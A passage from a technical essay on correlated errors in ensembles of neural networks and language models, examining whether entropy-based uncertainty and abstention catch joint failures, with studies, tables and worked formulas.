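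Despite this, the widest networks ranked clothing above digits slightly more reliably than the narrowest did. The AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848 for the disagreement term and from 0.833 to 0.851 for predictive entropy. Collapse is therefore a bigger problem for a fixed threshold than for a ranking, because a threshold chosen on narrow networks would flag too few inputs when applied to wide ones. However, Kirsch notes that earlier work found that similar networks ranked inputs markedly worse when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of digits.

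Kirsch's tentative explanation is that a wide network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones whose differences average out internally. In support, Kirsch split one wide network into ten smaller ones and recovered much of the disagreement found in an ensemble of wide networks. In one mathematical theory, infinitely wide networks trained under suitable conditions all arrive at the same function regardless of their random start, so members of such an ensemble would share every error and never disagree. Kirsch calls the connection between this theory and the explanation for real networks speculative.

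### How often models choose the same wrong answer

If shared training makes members err alike, different models should often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the company HuggingFace, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

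On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5% of Helm pairs exceeded the random rate. One Helm pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

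Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which features of a pair of models predict agreement. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, added 7.6. The coefficients also imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on their errors more often than two average models do, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. The finding also held for 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, with errors measured against human ratings.

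Random choice understates how often independent models would agree, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose three quarters of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two models choosing independently would then agree 59% of the time, which is nearly the Helm average. The result could therefore come from plausible wrong options as much as from similar models. Accurate models also miss fewer questions, and those they do miss may be unusually misleading or have a wrong answer key. Whatever the cause, an operator comparing the models' answers would not detect the errors on which they agree.

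*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that majority voting among its 15 models does not help because the models fail together. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate.

This conclusion is too strong. The 15 models average 74.6% accuracy, so the vote improved on a typical member by almost ten points, and only four models beat it. But if 15 models of that accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors took away most of the possible gain. An operator who knows which model is best would still get higher accuracy from that model than from the vote.

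### Confident errors in repeated answers

When models agree on a wrong answer, the disagreement term can miss the error. Predictive entropy misses it too only if each model is also confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest direct test of this. It audited self-agreement, the share of a model's repeated answers that match its most common one. High self-agreement means low entropy for that model.

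The data came from 53 "runners" completing an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Each put assigned questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or to one version with two styles of prompt, and collected 50 answers per question, for 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The rank correlation between confidence, measured by self-agreement, and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but often weak, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

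Self-agreement was least informative about correctness for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. That model reached at least 80% self-agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all GPQA cases, so keeping only these high-agreement, or confident, answers would barely have reduced the error rate. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, was slightly more accurate on the same questions and less often confident. Its confident answers were wrong 36% of the time.

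On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who asked the question, even though the runners wrote their own prompts, so these errors were not accidents of sampling. Some of the confidence came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, and both models chose option D too rarely regardless of its content. Biases like this can produce identical failures among members that have no misconception about the subject. An operator can expose these biases by reordering the options, but reordering does not expose a misconception.

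Ding acknowledges that the audit's runners may have shared code and that nobody recorded which dated version of each model they queried. A smaller re-run with recorded versions reproduced the pattern. GPT-4.1 reached 80% self-agreement on 81% of 48 questions, compared with 63% for the mini version, although both were 48% accurate.

Repeated answers from one model cannot show whether a different model would make the same error. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, on 46 GPQA questions. The expected counts below assume that each model tends toward certain wrong options but chooses independently of the other model.

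| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.07 |

The shared wrong answers were mostly confident, with average self-agreement of about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for the Claude models. None of the other studies comes as close to observing confident errors shared by models from different companies. But each pair of models is compared on only 12 to 15 questions, so one different answer would move an agreement rate by seven or eight percentage points. The pairs also overlap, since all four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. None of the four models is at the current frontier, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and it is best read as evidence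 that such errors exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

Newer models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which Ding's audit covered only through prompting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, which can answer with or without it using the same weights. Althoubi collected eight answers per question from two sizes of the model on five question sets. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model.

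Reasoning also improves accuracy, so the two modes get different questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. With reasoning, the share of questions answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore left operators fewer errors to find, but made the remaining ones harder to detect from repeated answers.

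Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning across 15 random samples. They tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

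Entropy computed after grouping replies by meaning detected the varying errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but did no better than chance on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. This failure largely follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for samples that didn't vary, so these errors were bound to have low entropy. They didn't select the correct answers in the same way. The probability a model assigned to its own words also failed, which is more informative. Its AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones.

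Selecting questions instead of errors avoids the circularity. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computed the same kind of entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people commonly hold false beliefs. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but they overlapped so much with right answers that the AUROC was only 0.58. If language models pick up popular misconceptions from human-written text, models from different companies should share many of them.

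Even so, a model's next-word probabilities can show uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between ten samples detected errors only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models. The entropy of the model's probabilities over possible next words, which doesn't depend on sampling, reached 0.686 and 0.732. Repeated sampling is therefore too coarse a measure to catch some confident errors, and an operator with access to the probabilities could catch a few more of them.

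### The share of joint failures that are confident

Defenders of entropy can accept all of this and still argue that confident shared errors are a small share of joint failures, and some evidence supports them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small model's wrong answers were identical in all ten samples, while the other 88% varied at least somewhat. Different models also don't always share their confident errors. Tan and colleagues report that the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

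Joint failures may also stem more from the questions than from the members. Of the five questions that all 15 models in the Colombian study missed, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one involved a point that divides legal doctrine.

None of these studies measured the share of joint failures on which every member has low entropy, and their figures cannot be combined to estimate it. The 12% is a share of one model's errors, and the 9.6% is a share of one model's self-consistent errors. The low-entropy share of joint failures also depends on the ensemble. It should be higher for copies of one network than for models from different companies, because the copies have more in common.

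Critics can answer that even a small share of confident joint failures matters, because these failures remain after the uncertain inputs are declined. Suppose all the members of an ensemble fail on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and every member is confident on 12 of them. Declining to answer the 2,000 most uncertain inputs might remove the other 88 failures, which would reduce the joint failure rate among answered inputs from 1% to 0.15%. But if entropy doesn't help predict joint failures among the remaining 8,000 inputs, a stricter threshold that declined half of them would remove only about six of the 12 failures, and the ensemble would answer half as many inputs at the same 0.15% failure rate.

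Both sides can be right about this example, because filtering by entropy removes most joint failures but cannot remove the rest. Which matters more depends on the error rate the operator can tolerate. A photo-sorting service might accept an error rate of 0.15%, but a hospital might not, especially as the members would be unanimous and confident on every remaining joint failure.

The errors that entropy misses may also make up a larger share of the total as models improve. In Tan and colleagues' results, larger models mainly made fewer of the errors that vary between samples, which are the ones entropy can detect. Althoubi's comparison suggests that reasoning has a similar effect. It is less certain whether different models' confident errors also coincide more often as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, but their measure does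 not account for the models' confidence.

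## Are errors more correlated where entropy is high?

To see whether errors are more correlated where entropy is high, an experimenter can sort test inputs into groups by entropy and compute ρ, the correlation between members' errors, within each group. Someone who thinks high uncertainty marks joint failures might expect ρ to be highest at high entropy, while someone worried about confident shared errors would expect it to be highest at low entropy.

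In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) ran the most direct test of this kind, on pairs of small image classifiers. They measured whether networks fail independently because, if they do, a manufacturer of self-driving cars could use several in a car's vision system and would need far less test data to show that the system is safe.

### The entropy-bin experiment

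Gottschalk and colleagues experimented with pairs of networks, using CIFAR-10 and the 26 classes of handwritten letters in EMNIST. The standard network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a final layer that produced the class probabilities. An alternative architecture added a third convolutional layer. The two networks in a pair could have the same or different training images, architectures and rules for drawing their random starting weights. This gave eight configurations, and each was run ten times.

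Across all test images, the error correlation was 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 whenever the two networks trained on the same images. Changing the architecture or the initialization rule made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on EMNIST and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

Networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, by about 1.5 percentage points on EMNIST and six on CIFAR-10. This is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues trained every network on half of the training images to keep the comparison fair, and a network's accuracy cannot depend on its partner's training images. The networks with separate images may have been trained on fewer images. If so, the separation itself explains only part of the drop in correlation.

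For the main test, they added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images by the sum into eight bins of equal size. The sum is twice the average member entropy, so the sorting does not use the disagreement term. The table gives the correlation in each bin for pairs that shared all three features and pairs that shared none.

| Entropy bin | EMNIST, all shared | EMNIST, none shared | CIFAR-10, all shared | CIFAR-10, none shared |
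|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 8 (highest) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Errors were less correlated where entropy was high in all eight configurations. In the highest-entropy bin, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 on EMNIST and from 0.23 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

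Even in the highest bin, a chi-squared test rejected independence. The rejection alone doesn't show that the correlation is large, because the chi-squared statistic for two sets of right/wrong scores is the number of images multiplied by the square of their correlation. With 1,250 images, one eighth of the CIFAR-10 test set, the test rejects independence at a correlation of only 0.06. The measured correlations are well above that, and large enough to matter in practice. If each network were wrong on 40% of the images in a bin, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong 54% of the time, compared with 40% if their errors were independent.

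Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation during training. Whenever one network misclassified a training image, they penalized the other for assigning probability to the same wrong class. In the highest EMNIST bin, the penalty cut the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07, which they still considered too high to assume independence. The lowest four EMNIST bins barely changed, staying at 0.96 or above. On CIFAR-10, the highest bin fell only from 0.33 to 0.21, while the third-lowest fell from 0.94 to 0.63. The penalty also changes the networks' confidence, so a bin may hold different images with and without it.

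Nobody appears to have repeated the entropy-bin experiment since. The closest later work, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), measured error correlations on images and text. On CIFAR-10, the errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of classifier. Correlation was more widespread among eight language models adapted to judge the sentiment of financial news. The study did not sort inputs by entropy, so its results are relevant to choosing ensemble members but do not test the entropy pattern. The evidence for that pattern comes from very simple networks and two sets of small images, and whether to expect it elsewhere depends on what causes it.

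### How difficulty produces the pattern

The difficulty function θ(x) offers one explanation. Treat the inputs in a bin as a small test set, and let p be the failure rate of an average member there. For two members drawn independently, the earlier formula then holds with every average taken over the bin:

ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)].

Since Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p² and p − E[θ²] = E[θ(1 − θ)], this is equivalent to

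1 − ρ = E[θ(1 − θ)] / [p(1 − p)].

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is zero for a trivial input, which no member gets wrong, and for an impossible one, which every member gets wrong. It is largest at θ = 0.5. A bin that contains only trivial and impossible inputs therefore has a correlation of exactly 1, however few of them are impossible. Inputs that only some members get wrong lower the correlation. If θ were 0.9 on every input in a bin, the correlation would be zero, even though two members would fail together on 81% of the inputs.

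Within a bin, ρ measures how sharply the inputs divide into trivial and impossible, not how hard they are. This fits the table if in-between inputs usually produce high entropy. When only some networks classify an image correctly, each network is often uncertain about it. Sorting by entropy moves such images into the upper bins and leaves mostly trivial images in the lower ones, with a few that every network misclassifies.

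Real test sets do divide this way. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 networks that differed in settings such as architecture, random initialisation and the order of the training data. All 13 correctly classified 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images, and all 13 misclassified 14.3%. If the images were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on less than 1% of images and all wrong on almost none. Eleven deliberately dissimilar networks gave a similar result. On 46.0% of images, at most one of them was wrong, and on 11.5%, at most one was right. Mislabelled images accounted for only a small part of the shared errors.

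Meding and colleagues measured agreement by "error consistency", which equals ρ when two networks have the same error rate. The 13 networks had nearly equal error rates. Error consistency was about 0.7 over all images. When they removed the trivial and impossible images, it fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero, as the formula predicts.

However, they classified the images using the results of the same networks whose agreement they then measured. This procedure mostly removes images that any two networks both get right or both get wrong, so it tends to lower the correlation whatever its cause. With only two networks, it would leave only images that exactly one gets right, and the correlation would be −1. The distortion is milder with 11 or 13 networks, but the near-zero values probably still make the networks look more independent than they are. A separate experiment gives better evidence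 that difficulty is a property of the images. People who were shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time.

Impossible inputs need not be rarer at high entropy, even though correlation is lower there. Chen analyses a simple case of the formula, in which a share π of questions defeats every model and each model errs independently with probability a on the rest. The failure rate of each model is then p = π + (1 − π)a, and the formula reduces to

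ρ = π(1 − a) / p.

Suppose that in every bin, 2% of inputs are so hard that every member misclassifies them. In a bin where members make no other errors, the error correlation ρ is 1. In a bin where members also fail independently on 30% of the remaining inputs, the error rate p is 0.314 and ρ is 0.04. Both bins have the same share of inputs that no member can classify, but the independent errors lower the correlation in the second bin.

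The answer format also affects how many inputs are impossible. When Chen gave language models graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write free responses to 79 of the same questions, which a panel of language models graded, every model failed on the same 10. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so guessing gives θ(x) = 0.75. Multiple-choice tests may therefore show lower correlations on hard questions than free-response tests would.

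Error rates also directly affect Pearson correlations, which could distort a comparison between bins. If two members have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.7, the Pearson correlation between their right/wrong scores is 0.49 when members err half the time and only about a quarter when they err 1% of the time. Chen warns against confusing the two coefficients. Doing so in an earlier analysis led Chen to conclude that all models failed together 32 times as often as predicted, but the corrected figure was about 2.5 times. In the entropy-bin experiment, the direct effect of error rates would lower correlations where errors are rare. The measured correlations were highest in the low-entropy bins, where errors should be rarest, so this effect cannot explain the pattern.

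### Confident members give the same answer

A simpler explanation doesn't involve the difficulty function. Summed entropy is low only when each network puts nearly all its probability on one class. Networks with similar training seldom favor different classes this strongly, so in the lowest bins they nearly always give the same answer and are therefore right or wrong together.

To see how closely they must agree, let d be the share of inputs on which exactly one of two members is right. If both members have failure rate p, they fail together on p − d/2 of inputs. Putting this into the definition of ρ gives

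ρ = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)].

If the members always give the same answer, d is zero and ρ is 1. But when errors are rare, even a little disagreement lowers the correlation considerably. If two members are each wrong on 0.2% of inputs, and exactly one of them is right on 0.1% of inputs, the correlation is 0.75. For it to reach 0.995, d could be at most about one input in 50,000. The correlations near 1 at the bottom of the table therefore mean that confident disagreement was much rarer than confident error, which was presumably already rare.

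Studies that train the same network repeatedly find something similar. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that they disagreed more often on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the probability that repeated runs gave to the labelled class of short text requests. This probability was consistently high for most requests and consistently low for some, probably because those were mislabelled. Where it averaged about 0.5, it varied from run to run and the predicted class often changed.

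Wrong labels look exactly like confident shared errors. If a letter "c" is labelled "e", two networks that read it correctly both count as wrong. A few such letters in a low-entropy bin could bring the correlation close to 1 even if the networks made no real mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues did not separate mislabelled images from real errors, so it is uncertain how many of the networks' confident joint failures would have harmed anyone.

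Some confident joint failures are real, though. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) found that combining networks did not help on inputs that a network classified with high probability. The paper's explanation is that networks' random differences tend to cancel near a class boundary they have learned, so combining them helps there. But a network can miss a boundary altogether because it is too simple or because the training data lacked suitable examples. It then confidently misclassifies a whole region of inputs, as do other networks with the same limitation.

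This explanation depends on the members being similar, so the pattern may be weaker for a mixed ensemble. In the bearing-fault study, the three dissimilar members did not all agree on 45% of the recordings in the low-entropy half. Members that learned in different ways can be confident and still disagree, and ρ could be well below 1 among their confident predictions.

Where confident members agree, nearly all their joint failures involve the same wrong answer. In the higher-entropy bins, members that are both wrong can more easily give different wrong answers.

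### Sorting inputs with separate members

The within-bin formula assumes that an input's bin depends on the input alone. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by the entropies of the two networks under test, so each image's bin also depended on those networks. This can create a correlation where none exists.

Suppose all inputs are equally difficult, so the formula gives a correlation of zero in every bin. On any given input, each member has an even chance of being confident or hesitant, depending only on its random start. Confident members are always right, and hesitant ones are wrong half the time. Count hesitation as an entropy of 1 and confidence as 0, and look at the inputs where the pair's entropies add up to 1. Exactly one member hesitates on each, and only that member can be wrong. Each member fails on a quarter of these inputs, but they never fail together, so

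ρ = (0 − 0.0625) / 0.1875 = −0.33.

Sorting by a sum tends to have this effect. When the sum is middling and one member is confident, the other must be unsure. This can rarely happen in the lowest bin, where both members must be confident. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how far correlation falls as entropy rises, although the effect cannot explain the values near 1 in the lowest bin.

An experimenter could remove the problem by training extra networks by the same process, sorting the images by the average entropy of those networks, and measuring error correlation only in a pair that took no part in the sorting. The bins are then fixed before the tested pair is drawn, so the formula applies. Gottschalk and colleagues ran every configuration ten times, so they already had suitable networks. They could have tested each pair in turn, using the other nine pairs to sort the images.

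The choice of networks used to sort the inputs also matters. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the two collections of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had used, applying a model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. Once they adjusted for difficulty, much of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

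Jo and colleagues show that this apparently strong support for difficulty as the explanation can mislead. In another experiment, they trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors appeared uncorrelated. Correlation among the forests' errors emerged after they added logistic regressions and neural networks. An estimate based only on forests cannot distinguish inputs that are hard in general from inputs that are hard only for forests.

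The same would happen with entropy. Separate members of the same kind are the right choice for checking the formula, because θ(x) is defined for one training process, but they cannot distinguish inputs that are hard for all models from inputs that are hard only for that kind of network. To investigate this, the experimenter can sort the inputs into new bins by the entropy of dissimilar members. If the tested pair's errors are more correlated within the new bins than within the original ones, the pair probably shares a weakness that the dissimilar members lack.

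Even a correlation of zero within a bin would not prove that members err independently. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint errors can be made to look independent if difficulty is defined in enough detail, with a separate value for each model on each question. An experimenter can therefore test whether members are independent given the input only after limiting what "difficulty" may include.

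In the analogous case of numerical estimation, a model's repeated answers are independent once the question and the prompt are fixed, but a prompt that several answers share can link their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small language models' rough estimates of quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. After the study subtracted the average error for each question and experimental run, the errors of answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, at −0.010 to 0.032. When it subtracted only the average for each question, the correlation was as high as 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used different versions of the prompt.

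In the entropy-bin experiment, shared training images may have a similar role to the shared prompt. In the highest EMNIST bin, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.45 for pairs trained on the same images and 0.25 to 0.28 for pairs trained on separate ones. Some of the correlation remaining at high entropy therefore seems to come from shared training data, although the networks' unequal accuracy leaves this in doubt.

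### Why low correlation can accompany many joint failures

Joint failures can be more common at high entropy even though errors are less correlated there. Suppose that, of 1,000 low-entropy inputs, every member fails on the same two and no member fails on the rest. On another 1,000 inputs with high entropy, the probability θ that a randomly drawn member fails is 0.3 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half. Two members drawn independently would then both fail on 0.2% of the low-entropy inputs, with an error correlation of 1, and on an expected 29% of the high-entropy inputs, with an error correlation of 0.16.

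| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each member | 0.2% | 50% |
| Joint failure rate | 0.2% | 29% |
| Joint failure rate if errors were independent | 0.0004% | 25% |
| Error correlation | 1 | 0.16 |
| Conditional failure rate | 100% | 58% |

For the high-entropy group, the joint failure rate is the average of 0.3² and 0.7², which is 0.29. The variance of θ is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, and dividing it by 0.25 gives the correlation of 0.16. The conditional failure rate is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58.

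Error correlation is about six times higher at low entropy, but joint failures are 145 times more common at high entropy. An operator who abstained where correlation was highest would therefore decline the 1,000 safest inputs while still answering the 1,000 most dangerous.

An operator deciding where to abstain needs the joint failure rate, which measures how often no member has the right answer. Correlation measures how far the members depart from independence, so a designer can use it to judge how wrong a safety calculation that assumes independence would be. The conditional failure rate is a more direct measure of what a second member adds. The second member is right on about 210 of the 500 high-entropy inputs that the first gets wrong, and on neither of the two low-entropy ones.

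The difference grows with more members. Five members would all fail on 8.5% of the high-entropy inputs, ten on 1.4%, and sixteen on 0.17%. That last rate is slightly below the 0.2% at low entropy, which adding members cannot reduce. This reversal requires that no high-entropy input is impossible. If 1% of them were, the joint failure rate there could never fall below 1%. ImageNet contains many impossible images, but Meding and colleagues did not measure their entropy.

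Pooling all 2,000 inputs gives a correlation of 0.44, which describes neither group. Part of it arises because both members are nearly always right in one group and often wrong in the other. For the same reason, EMNIST pairs with nothing in common can have an overall correlation of 0.58 in the entropy-bin experiment when the correlation in their highest-entropy bin is only 0.27.

In measured data, too, error correlation can fall without joint failures becoming rarer. The overall figures from Gottschalk and colleagues imply the joint failure rates below, assuming the two networks in each pair are about equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, training otherwise identical networks on separate images lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.66 but raised the joint failure rate from about 22% to 26%, because each network made more errors. On EMNIST, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.58 and the joint failure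 rate stayed at about 6.5%.

They measured joint failure more directly, as the share of images that all five networks in an ensemble misclassified. On EMNIST, the strongest penalty for sharing errors lowered the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but joint failure rose from 4% to 7%. The penalty had made some networks much less accurate, with one falling to 39%. A milder penalty lowered the correlation to 0.53 and joint failure to 3%, so reducing correlation can help if the networks stay accurate.

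In another test, five ordinarily trained networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five ordinarily trained networks that all read the same letters. All five networks failed together on 3% of digits and 4% of letters. These rates were similar despite the difference in correlation because the networks reading digits were individually wrong two to three times as often.

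Language models show a similar mismatch. On hard programming problems, Chen found an average correlation of 0.27 between models, about half the 0.53 on competition mathematics. Yet all the models failed on 7.9% of the programming problems, compared with 5.2% of the mathematics problems. On multiple-choice science questions the correlation was 0.25, close to that for programming, but there were no questions among the 130 that every model got wrong. The comparison is rough, because the groups contained 18, 67 and 52 models, and all the models failed on only five programming problems.

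Gottschalk and colleagues did not publish error rates for each entropy bin, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether joint failures follow the same pattern as in the two-group example. If errors were concentrated at high entropy, as the ranking studies suggest, most joint failures would probably be there too, despite the low correlation.

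## Does abstaining on uncertain inputs lower the joint failure rate?

Declining some inputs usually reduces the number of joint failures, even if those inputs are chosen at random. To judge whether an uncertainty score helps, an experimenter has to measure the joint failure rate among the inputs still answered.

### The risk–coverage curve for joint failure

A risk–coverage curve for joint failure plots R(c), the share of answered inputs on which every member is wrong, against coverage c, the share of inputs answered. To produce the curve, the ensemble answers a labelled test set in order of increasing uncertainty, and R(c) is recomputed after each input. At full coverage, R(c) equals β. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual version, which plots the accuracy of a single classifier's answers instead.

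The number of joint failures per input received is c × R(c). Random abstention lowers this number by reducing c, but R(c) stays at β on average, so the remaining answers are no safer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about false answers from language models, and so measures risk and coverage separately.

If D(c) is the joint failure rate among the declined inputs, then

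β = c R(c) + (1 − c) D(c).

Abstention therefore lowers the joint failure rate among answered inputs only if the declined inputs have a higher rate than the answered ones.

In the earlier two-group example, two members fail together on 2 of 1,000 low-entropy inputs and on an expected 290 of 1,000 high-entropy inputs.

| Inputs declined | Inputs answered | Joint failures | Per input received | Among answered inputs |
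|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 292 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A random half | 1,000 | 146 | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| The high-entropy half | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If the low-entropy group contained 50 confident shared errors instead of two, declining the high-entropy half would still remove all 290 joint failures there, but 50 would remain among the 1,000 answered inputs, a rate of 5%. As in the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, a stricter threshold may then reduce coverage without lowering the rate. It raises the rate if the shared errors are concentrated among the lowest-entropy inputs. For example, if 40 of the 50 errors were among the 500 least uncertain inputs, answering only those 500 would raise the rate to 8%. The number of confident shared errors therefore limits how far abstention can lower the joint failure rate.

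The benefit of abstaining depends on the number of members. With sixteen members and the original two shared errors, abstaining on the high-entropy half of inputs would raise the joint failure rate from 0.18% to 0.2%, because joint failures are slightly rarer in that half. An operator who takes a majority vote would still want to abstain on those inputs, because the majority is wrong on nearly half of them.

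### Answering only when every model agrees

If an ensemble answers only when all its members agree, ordinary accuracy figures give its joint failure rate on the inputs it answers. Whenever the ensemble is wrong, every member gave the same wrong answer, so its error rate on those inputs is also its joint failure rate.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested this rule with four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted every problem once, without seeing the others' work. The table shows joint failure rates calculated from the published accuracies.

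| Question set | Answered | Joint failures per question received | Joint failures among answered | Vote's error when it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 26.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
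| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13.1% | 3.0% | 23.1% | 63.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48.0% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 54.2% |

GPQA has a lower joint failure rate than OlympiadBench across all questions received, but its rate is three times as high among answered questions. The overall rate is low mostly because 87% of GPQA questions were declined. The AIME sets had no joint failures, but only 16 of their questions were answered, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

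The GPQA figure is also uncertain because it comes from six wrong answers out of 26, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 42%. Liu inspected the six and found that two were correct answers that the grader had rejected for their format. Counting those two as correct lowers the rate to 15%. In a third case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real shared mistakes. In one, all four models made the same assumption about how to count a particle's revolutions in an accelerator and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536.

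Liu did not inspect the errors on MMLU-Pro. One model was marked correct at least once in twelve attempts on only 48.9% of the questions there, so grading problems may have inflated that error count too.

The table doesn't give β, but Liu's formula for identical failures can supply an estimate. It starts from the difficulty function, assuming that θ(x) follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The models' average accuracy a and error correlation ρ determine the distribution. For M models, the probability that all are wrong is

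E[θᴹ] = the product of [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j) for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Each wrong model then gives one common wrong answer with probability s, so the probability of an identical failure is sᴹ × E[θᴹ].

Suppose four models are each 70% accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and each model that is wrong independently gives one particular wrong answer with probability s. All four fail together on 12.3% of questions. If s is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on only 0.8% of questions, so abstaining unless all four agree screens out 94% of the joint failures. If s is 0.9, they give the same wrong answer on 8.1% of questions, and the same rule screens out only a third of the joint failures.

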